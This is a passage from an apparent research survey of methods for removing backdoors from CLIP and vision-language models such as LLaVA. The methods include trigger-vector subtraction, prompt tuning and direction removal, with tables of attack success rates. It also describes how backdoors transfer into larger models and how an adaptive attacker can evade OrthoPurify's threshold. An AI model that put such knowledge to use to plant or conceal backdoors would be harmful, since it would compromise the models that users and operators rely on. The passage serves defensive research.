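Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also rely on triggered images, but use a second model to recognise them. Their method, EftCLIP, uses the backdoored CLIP to list the objects in an image. For a triggered photograph of a boat, the list might be "umbrella, boat, ocean, river, water". EftCLIP then uses FastSAM, a model that outlines objects, to try to locate each one. FastSAM finds the boat and the water but no umbrella. EftCLIP also cuts out the regions that FastSAM found and runs CLIP on each one separately. A label is suspicious if neither check supports it.

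Hossain and colleagues call this trigger detection, but the result is a word, "umbrella", rather than a pattern of pixels. The method therefore identifies the target label and the images it affects. It uses both to choose the clean pairs for CleanCLIP, with more examples of the labels that the trigger had displaced, and otherwise leaves the CleanCLIP repair unchanged.

The check recognised 87% to 90% of triggered images. These figures cover only triggered images, so they don't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm when CLIP misclassifies a clean image. The defender would also have to find triggered images to scan, either in the suspect training data or among images that users submit.

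EftCLIP improves only slightly on CleanCLIP. On the released CLIP with a BadNet backdoor, it left an ASR of 13.9%, compared with 17% for CleanCLIP, and an accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 57%. On a small model trained from scratch, the ASR was 9.7% instead of 10.6%. The CleanCLIP figures are almost identical to those published by Bansal and colleagues, so they may not come from a side-by-side test. Against WaNet, EftCLIP left an ASR of 12.3%, whereas Bansal and colleagues had reached 0.1% with plain CleanCLIP on a similar model. Knowing the target label seems to help little if the repair uses it only to select clean data and never trains against the trigger's effect.

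## Subtracting weights and tuning prompts

CleanCLIP and PAR retrain both of CLIP's encoders on 100,000 or more pairs, which takes hours and can damage what the model has learned. Two other approaches need less computation. One estimates which part of the weights encodes the backdoor and subtracts it. The other leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small number of learned vectors, called prompts, that stop the trigger from working.

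### The trigger vector

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work on task vectors. A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding this vector to a model's weights tends to add the skill that the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it tends to remove that skill.

Their method, TBAR (Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic), treats the backdoor as a skill of this kind:

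1. Add the trigger to about 1,500 images and pair them with captions about the target label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the poisoned model on these pairs alone, which reinforces the backdoor.
3. Subtract the poisoned model's weights from the copy's weights. The result is the trigger vector.
4. Subtract a scaled version of this vector from the poisoned model.

In symbols,

$$
\hat\tau = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b
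\qquad
\hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau
$$

Here θ_b are the weights of the backdoored model, θ_{b+t} are the weights after the extra training on triggered pairs, and α is the scale.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with values (0.40, 0.90), and the extra training changed them to (0.41, 1.10). The trigger vector is then (0.01, 0.20). With a scale of 3, the repaired weights are

$$
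(0.40,\;0.90) - 3\times(0.01,\;0.20) = (0.37,\;0.30)
$$

The first weight hardly changes, while the second, which responded most to the triggered pairs, falls by two thirds.

The defender cannot tell from the length of the trigger vector how much to subtract, because the extra training starts from a model that already has the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore choose the scale by testing a range of values on a small validation set. The scale need not be exact. For WaNet, a scale 10% higher or lower than the best one barely affected the ASR and changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

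When Abdelraheem and colleagues used a reconstructed trigger, the real trigger's ASR kept falling after the reconstructed one had stopped working. They therefore keep raising the scale, typically for ten more steps, unless accuracy drops below a set limit.

### Whether the backdoor is separate from other knowledge

Subtraction can remove a backdoor without other damage only if the weights encode it separately from everything else. Let τ_c be the weight change that clean training causes and τ_t the change that the trigger causes, both relative to the original weights θ_0. If the two are fully separate, the model's output f satisfies

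$$
f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)=
\begin{cases}
f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{if } x \text{ is clean}\\
f(x;\,\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ has the trigger}
\end{cases}
$$

Adding the trigger vector then makes no difference to clean images, and adding the clean vector makes no difference to triggered ones.

To test this, Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on three labelled datasets with 3% of the images poisoned: ImageNet, CIFAR100 (small pictures of objects) and SUN397 (scenes). They estimated the trigger vector and took the rest of the weight change as the clean vector. They then added the vectors at many scales, both together and one at a time, and found that the predictions rarely differed over a wide range of scales.

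Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested whether a trigger vector from one model works on another. They computed vectors on the ImageNet model and subtracted them from the CIFAR100 and SUN397 models, which had the same triggers. For the noise patch, this cut the ASR from 99.9% to 0.02% on CIFAR100 and from 91.2% to 1.0% on SUN397. The SUN397 model had a different target label, "river" instead of "orange", so the vector seems to capture the response to the trigger more than the link to a particular label. All three models started from the same CLIP weights, which probably helped the vectors transfer.

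The separation is incomplete. Transferring the vector for the noise overlay to SUN397 lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional encoder, removing the noise patch with a vector from the same model lowered SUN397 accuracy from 77.0% to 67.5%.

### Results with known and reconstructed triggers

Abdelraheem and colleagues also poisoned complete CLIP models, using 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. To reconstruct the trigger, they used DECREE, a 2023 method for detecting backdoored encoders. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images similar embeddings, so it needs no list of classes. They then added this pattern to clean images, checked which ImageNet class the model predicted, and wrote captions for that class.

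The table shows results for a ViT-B/32. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and ASR second, in percent. Gradient ascent is another way to train against triggered pairs.

| Repair | Noise patch (BadNet) | Noise overlay (Blended) | Warping (WaNet) | Regular wave (SIG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 / 84.5 | 61.4 / 99.7 | 61.3 / 93.1 | 61.4 / 99.0 |
| CleanCLIP | 51.4 / 4.1 | 51.0 / <0.1 | 51.1 / <0.1 | 51.1 / 5.5 |
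| TBAR, known trigger | 59.3 / 0.4 | 60.5 / <0.1 | 60.1 / <0.1 | 59.0 / 0.4 |
| Gradient ascent, known trigger | 59.9 / 8.0 | 59.9 / <0.1 | 58.7 / <0.1 | 58.3 / 0.1 |
| TBAR, DECREE | 60.3 / 0.3 | 55.6 / 0.9 | 56.9 / 0.6 | 55.4 / 5.4 |
| Gradient ascent, DECREE | 60.4 / 8.3 | 56.9 / 76.4 | 60.2 / 35.7 | 56.5 / 3.0 |

With the real trigger, TBAR nearly eliminates all four backdoors and lowers accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. With DECREE's substitute trigger, it still works well, but accuracy falls by four to six points for every attack except the noise patch.

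CleanCLIP loses about ten points in this comparison, which probably makes TBAR look better than it should. Abdelraheem and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate Bansal and colleagues used for the released model.

The larger ViT-L/14 lost less accuracy. With the real trigger, TBAR reduced the ASR to 0.2% or less for the noise patch, the noise overlay, WaNet and BadCLIP. Accuracy fell by about two points for BadCLIP and by less than one for the others. CleanCLIP left BadCLIP with an ASR of 73.6%. With DECREE's substitute trigger, TBAR left the noise patch with an ASR of 15.3%. Accuracy had barely changed, so subtracting more might have removed more of the backdoor.

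TBAR's main weakness is that it needs a usable trigger. DECREE does not detect BadCLIP, so TBAR has no result for that attack when the trigger is unknown. For SIG, DECREE's pattern made the poisoned model predict "television", but it had the same effect on a clean CLIP model. Abdelraheem and colleagues found the real target, "banana", only by comparing the two models' class scores. This comparison requires a clean CLIP model, as UBT does. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test stripes, triangles or printed text.

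### Why gradient ascent overshoots

Gradient ascent trains on the triggered pairs in reverse, so that each step raises the loss:

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)
$$

where η is the learning rate. With the real trigger, one or two passes over the pairs can match TBAR. Further passes often cause a sharp drop in clean accuracy. The loss can keep rising after the backdoor has gone, and many of the changes that raise it also damage the rest of the model.

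TBAR avoids this by training normally and then subtracting the resulting change in weights. The subtraction moves the weights along a fixed line, so the defender only has to choose how far to move them.

Gradient ascent is even less stable with a reconstructed trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that it often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced accuracy. Stopping when accuracy falls to a set limit prevents the worst losses but can leave the backdoor in place. This may explain why, in the table, the noise overlay still worked on 76.4% of images after gradient ascent with DECREE. On the ViT-L/14, it still worked on 99.9%.

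### Prompts inside the image encoder

A Vision Transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. An additional vector collects information from the others and becomes the image embedding. A defender can insert learned vectors, called prompts, between the layers to influence how the encoder processes the image without changing its weights.

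Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, insert 50 prompts at each of nine layers in a ViT-B/32. This adds 0.34 million trainable numbers, or 0.27% of the number that CleanCLIP adjusts. Training uses 16 labelled images per class and combines two losses:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}}
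\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\cos\big(c_d,\,\sigma_d\big)
$$

The first loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct label. In the second, c_d is the collecting vector after layer d with the prompts in place, σ_d is the corresponding vector in the original backdoored encoder, and n is the number of layers compared. Lowering the second loss makes the encoder's internal vectors differ from the original's.

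PAR uses a similar push, but it changes the weights and relies on captions to recover accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the push contributes. Against BadCLIP, prompt tuning with the label loss alone left an ASR of 96.7%, and adding the second loss reduced it to 2.8%.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that CLIP has learned many visual features irrelevant to the task, including the trigger. The label loss preserves the features that help identify the classes, and the repelling loss discourages the rest. In line with this, the tuned encoder's vectors changed less when they added noise, blur, colour changes or the trigger to an image.

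Their main result is an ASR of 2.76% on the BadCLIP model, compared with 89.70% after CleanCLIP and 99.83% without any repair. The repaired model also labelled 53.9% of triggered images correctly, close to the 55.3% for a CLIP that was never poisoned, while CleanCLIP reached only 4.3%. Training took 45 minutes, compared with almost four hours for CleanCLIP.

### Prompts for each class

A defender can also leave the image embeddings unchanged and move the caption embeddings, which changes the boundaries between classes in zero-shot classification. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Neural Antidote* with Class-wise Backdoor Prompt Tuning (CBPT), which replaces the words before each class name with four learned vectors.

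Triggered images lie some distance from real images of the target in embedding space, so the embedding of the "banana" caption can move away from them and still match real bananas. For example, tuning might lower a triggered dog photograph's similarity to "banana" from 0.31 to 0.12 and raise its similarity to "dog" from 0.14 to 0.20 without changing the image embedding.

CBPT trains on substitutes for the unknown trigger:

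1. For each labelled image, find the wrong class with the most similar caption and treat it as the suspected target.
2. Among the real images of that class, pick the one whose embedding is furthest from the image's own.
3. Search for a faint change that moves the image's embedding towards that example and away from its original position.
4. Adjust the class prompts so that both the original and the altered image receive the correct label.

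For an image x with true label y, altered version x′ and suspected target t, the prompts minimise

$$
-\log p(y\mid x) - a\log p(y\mid x') - 0.4\log\big(1-p(t\mid x')\big) + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}
$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a label, and a is a weight. The last term keeps the predictions for the altered image close to those for the original.

The choice of example in step 2 affects the ASR. After a BadCLIP attack, the ASR was 0.5% when Kong and colleagues used the furthest example, 7.6% with a random one and 24.7% with the closest. The furthest example probably forces a larger change to the image, which gives the prompts more to correct.

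The table compares the ASR, in percent, for both prompt methods.

| Attack | ViT-B/32, poisoned | After CleanCLIP | After image prompts | ResNet-50, poisoned | After CleanCLIP | After class prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 82.7 | 23.8 | 0.1 | 96.5 | 19.4 | 0.1 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 98.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 87.2 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
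| Regular wave (SIG) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 77.7 | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| SSBA | 60.0 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| TrojVQA | 99.8 | 85.6 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 45.8 | 0.3 |
| BadCLIP | 99.8 | 89.7 | 2.8 | 98.8 | 94.4 | 0.5 |

Class prompts reduced the average ASR from 85.17% to 0.39%, and average accuracy stayed at 58.9%. Image prompts changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

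CleanCLIP may be a weak baseline here, at least for BadCLIP. Singh and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP's settings and got the ASR down to 40.1% on a ResNet-50 and 19.6% on a ViT-B/32, still far above the ASRs for prompt tuning.

The accuracy figures also favour the prompt methods, because these methods train on labelled ImageNet images and are tested on the same classes. The labels can raise accuracy and so hide some of the damage from the repair. With one learned vector per class, accuracy on the BadNet model rose from 58.8% to 60.6%. Longer prompts lowered accuracy, to 55.8% with 16 vectors.

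### The encoder keeps its backdoor

Neither prompt method changes the encoder's weights. If someone copies the model without the prompts, or a software update drops them, the backdoor works as before.

Class prompts protect only classification with the learned captions. A triggered image keeps its old embedding, so an ordinary caption that mentions "banana" will still match it. Image search and linear classifiers trained on the encoder also remain vulnerable. Each new class or task needs its own prompts. Kong and colleagues also tested class prompts on sketches, artworks and other unusual images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test photographs, the ASR rose by only 0.12 percentage points. All these tests use ImageNet's classes, so they do not cover changes in the classes themselves.

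Image prompts protect more widely because they change the image embedding itself. Zhang and colleagues tuned them on ImageNet and tested them on other datasets without further training. The noise-patch attack succeeded on 2.3% of images in Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, and 2.9% in OxfordPets. Accuracy on Caltech101 fell from 93.1% to 89.3%.

The image prompts did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that often mislead ImageNet classifiers. BadCLIP's ASR was 12.8%, and accuracy fell from 30.8% to 16.8%. The prompts suppress features that weren't useful for the training images, but another task may need those features. Changing the task therefore weakens the prompts' protection but doesn't necessarily end it. The method also requires a Vision Transformer, so it can't repair a ResNet.

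### Whether a CLIP backdoor carries over to larger models

Large vision-language models such as LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. A small network called an adapter converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. Singh and colleagues remark that a backdoor planted through poisoned image-caption pairs does not simply transfer to such a model and is not effective without the text encoder, but they give no measurement alongside this remark.

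Other results show that a backdoored image encoder can affect a larger model that uses it. Zhang and colleagues put a poisoned CLIP encoder into LLaVA-1.5, and 95.1% of the model's captions for triggered images mentioned the target. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), which introduced BadVision, also describes an attack that aims only to make the model's answers wrong. With this backdoor in the encoder alone, LLaVA's score for matching human captions was 2.4 on triggered images, compared with 91.2 with a clean encoder.

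Both attacks are stronger than the one Singh and colleagues considered. BadVision trains the encoder directly, and Zhang and colleagues optimised their trigger against CLIP's image encoder. A simple trigger planted only through the training data may transfer less well, because poisoning acts on CLIP's single image embedding, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors from different parts of the image. However, the noise patch still worked when Bansal and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a linear classifier, so removing the text encoder is not enough to make a model safe.

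Image prompts reduced the ASR in LLaVA to 0%, compared with 23.0% for CleanCLIP. Both repairs made the captions worse. Their BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human captions, fell from 6.2 to 4.5 with image prompts and to 4.3 with CleanCLIP.

### Removing hijacked directions

Fine-tuning a large vision-language model's adapter on poisoned data can also give the model a backdoor, even if the CLIP encoder is clean. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repairs such models by editing the weights. Its method, OrthoPurify, needs the adapter's original weights and a small set of clean examples, 64 in the main experiments.

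1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to obtain the weight update, ΔW.
2. Fine-tune the original adapter for eight steps on the clean examples, which gives a harmless update for comparison.
3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into separate directions, to find the ten strongest directions in each update.
4. Match the two sets of directions as closely as possible. Any direction in the suspect update that is still more than 50 degrees from its match counts as hijacked.
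5. Remove the part of the suspect update that lies along the hijacked directions.

The last step is a single calculation:

$$
W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\,D D^{\top}
$$

where the columns of D are the hijacked directions. For example, if one row of the update is (0.3, 0.4) and the hijacked direction is (0, 1), the repair removes the 0.4 and keeps the 0.3.

Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, in both captioning and question answering. OrthoPurify reduced the ASR to 0% in every case. For the noise patch in LLaVA captioning, it took 46 seconds, while ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples took 25 minutes and left an ASR of 98.4%. But OrthoPurify also lowered the question-answering score of a LLaVA model that was never poisoned from 71.0 to 66.9.

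The choice of directions matters more than their number. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead, the average ASR stayed between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack.

They also tried keeping only the hijacked directions and discarding the rest of the update. This gave a low ASR, so the backdoor also depends on other parts of the update. That fits poorly with the idea behind TBAR, that a separate trigger vector controls the backdoor by itself. The two teams studied different parts of different models, so both could be right. Subtraction may also work without complete separation, as long as it removes something the backdoor depends on.

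OrthoPurify works on more than adapters. When BadVision had backdoored only LLaVA's CLIP encoder, OrthoPurify reduced the ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%. It also removed a noise-patch backdoor from a CLIP image classifier, cutting the ASR from 95.3% to 0% without lowering accuracy.

An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the harmless directions. With the standard threshold of 50 degrees, the ASR stayed above 91% for every working version of this attack. A threshold of 20 degrees brought it back to 0%. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest using the lowest threshold that does not reduce performance on clean data.

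For CLIP, the biggest limitation is the need for clean original weights, which do not exist if the original training data was poisoned. TBAR can work from the poisoned weights without clean ones, but it needs the trigger or a good reconstruction of it.

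## How the pretraining objective affects removal

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on models that had learned their backdoors under the image-text loss alone. Many successors to CLIP add losses to raise zero-shot accuracy. SLIP, for example, adds a loss that compares images with altered copies of themselves. Verma and colleagues therefore tested whether CleanCLIP also works on models poisoned while training with such a loss. CleanCLIP did worse on these models in every comparison, though the reason is still unclear.

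### Two kinds of poisoned model

Verma and colleagues pretrained some models with the image-text loss alone and others with the combined loss, the sum of the image-text and single-modality losses. CleanCLIP uses the same combined loss for repair, but its cleaning set contained no poisoned pairs, unlike the pretraining data.

Most of the models had a ResNet-50 image encoder and were trained from scratch on either the 3 million pairs of CC3M or 6 million pairs from CC12M, a larger collection of the same kind. In both cases, 0.05% of the pairs carried the BadNet noise patch and a caption about bananas.

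The combined loss gave higher accuracy, so for each combined-loss model Verma and colleagues used the saved version whose accuracy was closest to that of the corresponding image-text model, rather than the best version. This makes the accuracies after repair easy to compare.

They then ran CleanCLIP for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs at many learning rates, and measured accuracy and ASR after every pass. For each model, they reported the most accurate version with an ASR of 5% or less.

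| Training data | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | Image-text | 16.00% | 16.49% |
| 3 million pairs | Combined | 17.04% | 14.16% |
| 6 million pairs | Image-text | 23.76% | 24.04% |
| 6 million pairs | Combined | 23.86% | 13.05% |

Removing the backdoor did not reduce accuracy when the model was pretrained with the image-text loss, but the model pretrained with the combined loss on 6 million pairs lost almost half of its accuracy.

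A poor choice of learning rates is unlikely to explain this gap, because Verma and colleagues searched more widely for the model that was harder to clean. On 6 million pairs, they tried 23 learning rates, up to 0.003, for the combined-loss model and 12, up to 0.00003, for the image-text model.

### Other attacks, encoders and ways of poisoning

Verma and colleagues repeated the comparison with the label-consistent attack, with a Vision Transformer, and with OpenAI's released CLIP, which they poisoned by fine-tuning. The table gives the relative change in accuracy at an ASR of 5% or less.

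| Model | Attack | Change with image-text loss | Change with combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | BadNet | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | BadNet | +1% | −45% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | Label-consistent | +10% | −16% |
| Vision Transformer, 6 million pairs | BadNet | −30% | −41% |
| Released ResNet-50, fine-tuned on 6 million pairs | BadNet | −17% | −33% |

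Removing the backdoor always reduced accuracy more in models pretrained with the combined loss, but the size of the difference varied widely. With the Vision Transformer, even the model pretrained with the image-text loss alone lost 30% of its accuracy, so the choice of encoder mattered more there than the added loss.

The 10% gain under the label-consistent attack probably comes from the extra training rather than from removing the backdoor. These models are weak, so another 20 passes over clean pairs with an added loss can improve them.

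The most informative comparison uses the released model. Both versions started from the same weights, which OpenAI had trained with the image-text loss on 400 million pairs, and differed only in the short stage when they learned the backdoor. The gap still appeared, so the loss used during poisoning seems to matter even when the rest of the pretraining is the same.

Cleaning combined-loss models is also more sensitive to a few poisoned pairs left in the cleaning set. Their accuracy and ASR fluctuate more during cleaning, which makes it harder to know when to stop.

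### Whether a "stronger" objective is to blame

In the abstract of their 2025 journal version, Verma and colleagues link backdoors that are harder to remove to "stronger pre-training objectives", meaning those that give higher zero-shot accuracy. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they tested one added loss and compared models with matched accuracy. A difference in accuracy therefore cannot explain why one model was harder to clean than the other.

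The results on the released model are also evidence against accuracy as the cause. After poisoning, the combined-loss version was slightly less accurate than the image-text version (59.81% compared with 60.30%), but it lost about twice as much accuracy during repair.

More accurate models are not always harder to clean. With the image-text loss, the model trained on 6 million pairs was about 1.5 times as accurate as the one trained on 3 million, but CleanCLIP removed the backdoor from both without reducing their accuracy.

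Verma and colleagues also describe the combined loss as making the backdoor itself stronger. The ASR before repair gives no sign of this.

| Model | Attack | ASR with image-text loss | ASR with combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | BadNet | 99.88% | 99.03% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | BadNet | 99.98% | 99.45% |
| ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | Label-consistent | 88.27% | 88.01% |
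| Released ResNet-50, fine-tuned on 6 million pairs | BadNet | 99.20% | 90.24% |

The combined-loss models had a slightly lower ASR in three cases and a clearly lower ASR in the fourth. A backdoor can be hard to remove without having an especially high ASR, as CleanCLIP's results with different numbers of poisoned pairs also suggest. But then calling a backdoor "stronger" only means that it is harder to remove, and doesn't explain why.

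Bansal and colleagues also trained poisoned models with the combined loss to see whether it would prevent backdoors. Their models were not more accurate overall. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after training on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs.

| Attack | Image-text loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.1 / 99.9 | 16.6 / 90.7 |
| Blended | 18.3 / 99.5 | 18.5 / 99.2 |
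| WaNet | 18.8 / 99.2 | 16.9 / 88.4 |
| Label-consistent | 19.3 / 83.6 | 18.5 / 0.01 |

The added loss lowered accuracy under three of the four attacks and hardly changed it under the fourth, Blended. Whether the combined loss is "stronger" therefore depends on the training set-up. Bansal and colleagues do not report cleaning these models, so their results don't show whether the combined loss makes removal harder even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

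### The conflicting results on the label-consistent attack

The two papers' results differ most for the label-consistent attack. The combined loss stopped it in Bansal et al. (0.01% attack success rate) but not in Verma et al. (88.01%).

Both studies used a noise patch, the target "banana" and, for the combined loss, batches of 128 pairs. However, Verma and colleagues doubled the number of pairs, the number of poisoned pairs and the peak learning rate. The share of poisoned pairs was therefore the same, but their model was trained on more examples that linked the patch to bananas.

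This attack was initially the weakest of the four, so it may be close to the limit of what the model can learn. If so, a modest change in training might determine whether the model learns the backdoor at all. Neither team varied these settings one at a time or reports repeated runs, so the cause is unknown. Still, the 88.01% result shows that the single-modality loss does not reliably prevent this attack.

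### Adding a new objective to the repair

CleanCLIP might fail on models pretrained with the combined loss because it fine-tunes them with that same loss. A model that already fits a loss will probably change little when trained on it again.

To test this explanation, Verma and colleagues added deep clustering to the repair of the combined-loss model trained on 6 million pairs. Deep clustering trains the image encoder as a classifier without human labels:

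1. Assign each image in the cleaning set to one of 1,000 groups. The group number serves as a provisional label.
2. Attach a linear classifier to the image encoder.
3. Train the encoder and the classifier to predict the provisional labels, while continuing to train with CleanCLIP's two losses.
4. Whenever the labels are recomputed, start again with a new classifier.

The total loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{image-text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}
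\qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(\hat y_j \mid I_j)
$$

Here ŷ_j is the provisional label of image j, p is the probability the classifier assigns to that label, and w is the weight of the new loss.

Verma and colleagues obtained the labels in two ways. They grouped the encoder's own embeddings into 1,000 clusters, and separately used SigLIP, a much better image-text model, to sort the images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. SigLIP labels 83.08% of ImageNet images correctly. The SigLIP version shows how well deep clustering could work with good labels, although an owner with access to such a model would have little need to repair one with 24% accuracy.

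Neither version removed the backdoor while keeping the model's accuracy. Verma and colleagues conclude that using different losses for pretraining and repair is not enough. The repair still included both original losses, so it overlapped with the pretraining. But they tried values of w up to 50, at which the new loss should dominate, so this overlap is probably not the main problem.

The result seems to conflict with the success of supervised fine-tuning, which also trains the image encoder as a classifier. Bansal and colleagues used it to reduce ASR to about 0%, but on image-text models. They also measured accuracy with the new classifier, while Verma and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy, which falls when the image encoder drifts from the text encoder. Supervised fine-tuning might therefore still work for an owner of a combined-loss model who needs only a fixed list of classes, but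 Verma and colleagues did not test this.

### Disturbing the weights

Two other remedies try to dislodge the backdoor by changing the weights more forcefully. The first, heavy regularisation, adds a penalty on large weights to the fine-tuning loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{regularised}} = \mathcal{L} + \gamma\,\|\theta\|^2
$$

The penalty pulls the weights θ towards zero unless the training data keeps them in place. It should therefore weaken associations that clean pairs do not support, such as the one between the trigger and "banana". Earlier work had used heavy regularisation to remove backdoors from vision and language models. Verma and colleagues tried nine values of the penalty strength γ, each with eight learning rates. They added the penalty to the image-text loss, the single-modality loss and their sum. No combination cleaned the model without a large loss of accuracy.

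The other remedy, called "shrink and perturb", changes the weights once, before fine-tuning begins:

$$
\theta \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)
$$

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, shrinks every weight, and p is random noise with standard deviation σ. For example, with λ = 0.9 and a noise value of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.46. Researchers originally proposed the technique to help a trained network learn better from new data.

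Verma and colleagues made 75 altered copies of the poisoned model with different values of λ and σ. They picked the most accurate copy with an ASR below 15% and fine-tuned it with CleanCLIP at eight learning rates. A real defender could not make this choice without the trigger. Even with this advantage, the method did not produce a clean model that kept its accuracy.

Singh and colleagues argue that CleanCLIP works by moving the weights away from their poisoned values in an arbitrary direction. But for a model pretrained with the combined loss, a random move followed by retraining was not enough to remove the backdoor. PAR might do better because it keeps the embeddings away from their poisoned state during recovery, but Singh and colleagues did not test it on such a model.

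### More data, more passes and more weight

Verma and colleagues also tried to get more out of CleanCLIP itself. They again used the combined-loss model trained on 6 million pairs.

| Change to CleanCLIP | Relative loss of accuracy at an ASR of 5% or less |
|---|---|
| None (100,000 pairs, 20 passes) | 45% |
| 200,000 pairs | about 90% |
| Up to 100 passes | about 24% |
| Weight of 2, 4, 6 or 8 on the single-modality loss | no successful repair and no clear trend |

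The loss of accuracy doubled when the cleaning set grew from 100,000 to 200,000 pairs. This is surprising, because more clean data should not make the repair worse. The difference is probably due to the learning rates tested. Verma and colleagues tried ten rates between 0.00003 and 0.001 with the smaller set but only one in that range with the larger set, so they may have missed the best rate for the larger set. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that more data does not help.

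Training longer, for up to 100 passes, reduced the loss of accuracy from 45% to about 24%, which leaves the model at roughly 18% accuracy. Verma and colleagues count this as a failure because the image-text model lost no accuracy in 20 passes. But the result also means that the 45% loss partly reflects how long they trained, and that the backdoor can be removed with a smaller loss. They did not train beyond 100 passes, so the loss might shrink further.

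The results for the weight of the single-modality loss differ from those of Bansal and colleagues, who found that more weight lowered the ASR of an image-text model. The combined-loss model had already trained on the single-modality loss for up to 64 passes over 6 million pairs, so giving that loss more weight may add little. The test was also fairly small, with four learning rates for each weight.

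### Possible explanations

The failed remedies suggest that CleanCLIP's trouble with combined-loss models does not come only from giving the single-modality loss too little weight. Neither a new loss nor random changes to the model's weights solved it. These experiments do not show how the combined loss changes the backdoor.

One possibility is that the single-modality loss rewards the image encoder for using the trigger to match an image with its altered copy. With 0.05% of the pairs poisoned and 128 pairs in a batch, the expected number of other triggered images alongside a given triggered image is

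$$
127 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.06
$$

In about 94% of cases, a triggered image is the only triggered image in its batch. Its altered copy usually still contains the patch, perhaps rotated or recoloured, so the encoder can find the right copy from the patch alone. It can therefore lower its loss by representing the patch clearly, even after such alterations. Meanwhile, the image-text loss links the patch to "banana".

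This could explain why the same loss has opposite effects during pretraining and cleaning. No image in the cleaning set has the trigger, so the loss does not reward the encoder for continuing to recognise it. In poisoned pretraining data, the loss may train the encoder to recognise the trigger under the same alterations that CleanCLIP later uses. This explanation is speculative, and it does not fit Bansal and colleagues' finding that the combined loss stopped the label-consistent attack.

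Leaving the trigger out of the altered copies during pretraining would test whether the matching of triggered images makes the backdoor hard to remove. If the backdoor then became easy to remove, the matching would be the likely cause. Another experiment could add only the image half or only the text half of the single-modality loss. This would show whether the findings apply to SLIP, which adds a loss for images but not for texts.

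Verma and colleagues also used different batch sizes for the two kinds of model, 256 for the image-text loss and 128 for the combined loss. Over the same number of passes through the data, the smaller batches give twice as many weight updates. They also change the image-text loss itself, because each image is compared with fewer wrong captions.

Batch size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Bansal and colleagues trained their image-text models with batches of 128, and CleanCLIP still removed most of the BadNet backdoor with little loss of accuracy. It did not reach the 5% mark, but they used only one learning rate and half as many passes. Batch size may still have a smaller effect.

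Verma and colleagues also chose the saved model versions differently for the two losses. For the image-text loss, they took the most accurate version from the whole training run. For the combined loss, they took a version that matched it in accuracy, which may have come from a different stage of training. The learning rate falls during training, so a version from an earlier stage has had less time to converge, which could make its backdoor easier or harder to remove. Repeating the comparison with equal batch sizes and fully trained models would settle both questions.

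### SigLIP and its different loss

Singh and colleagues tested PAR and CleanCLIP on SigLIP, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. SigLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder like CLIP, but its loss treats every possible pairing in a batch as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-z_{jk}\,(a\langle I_j,T_k\rangle+b)\big)}
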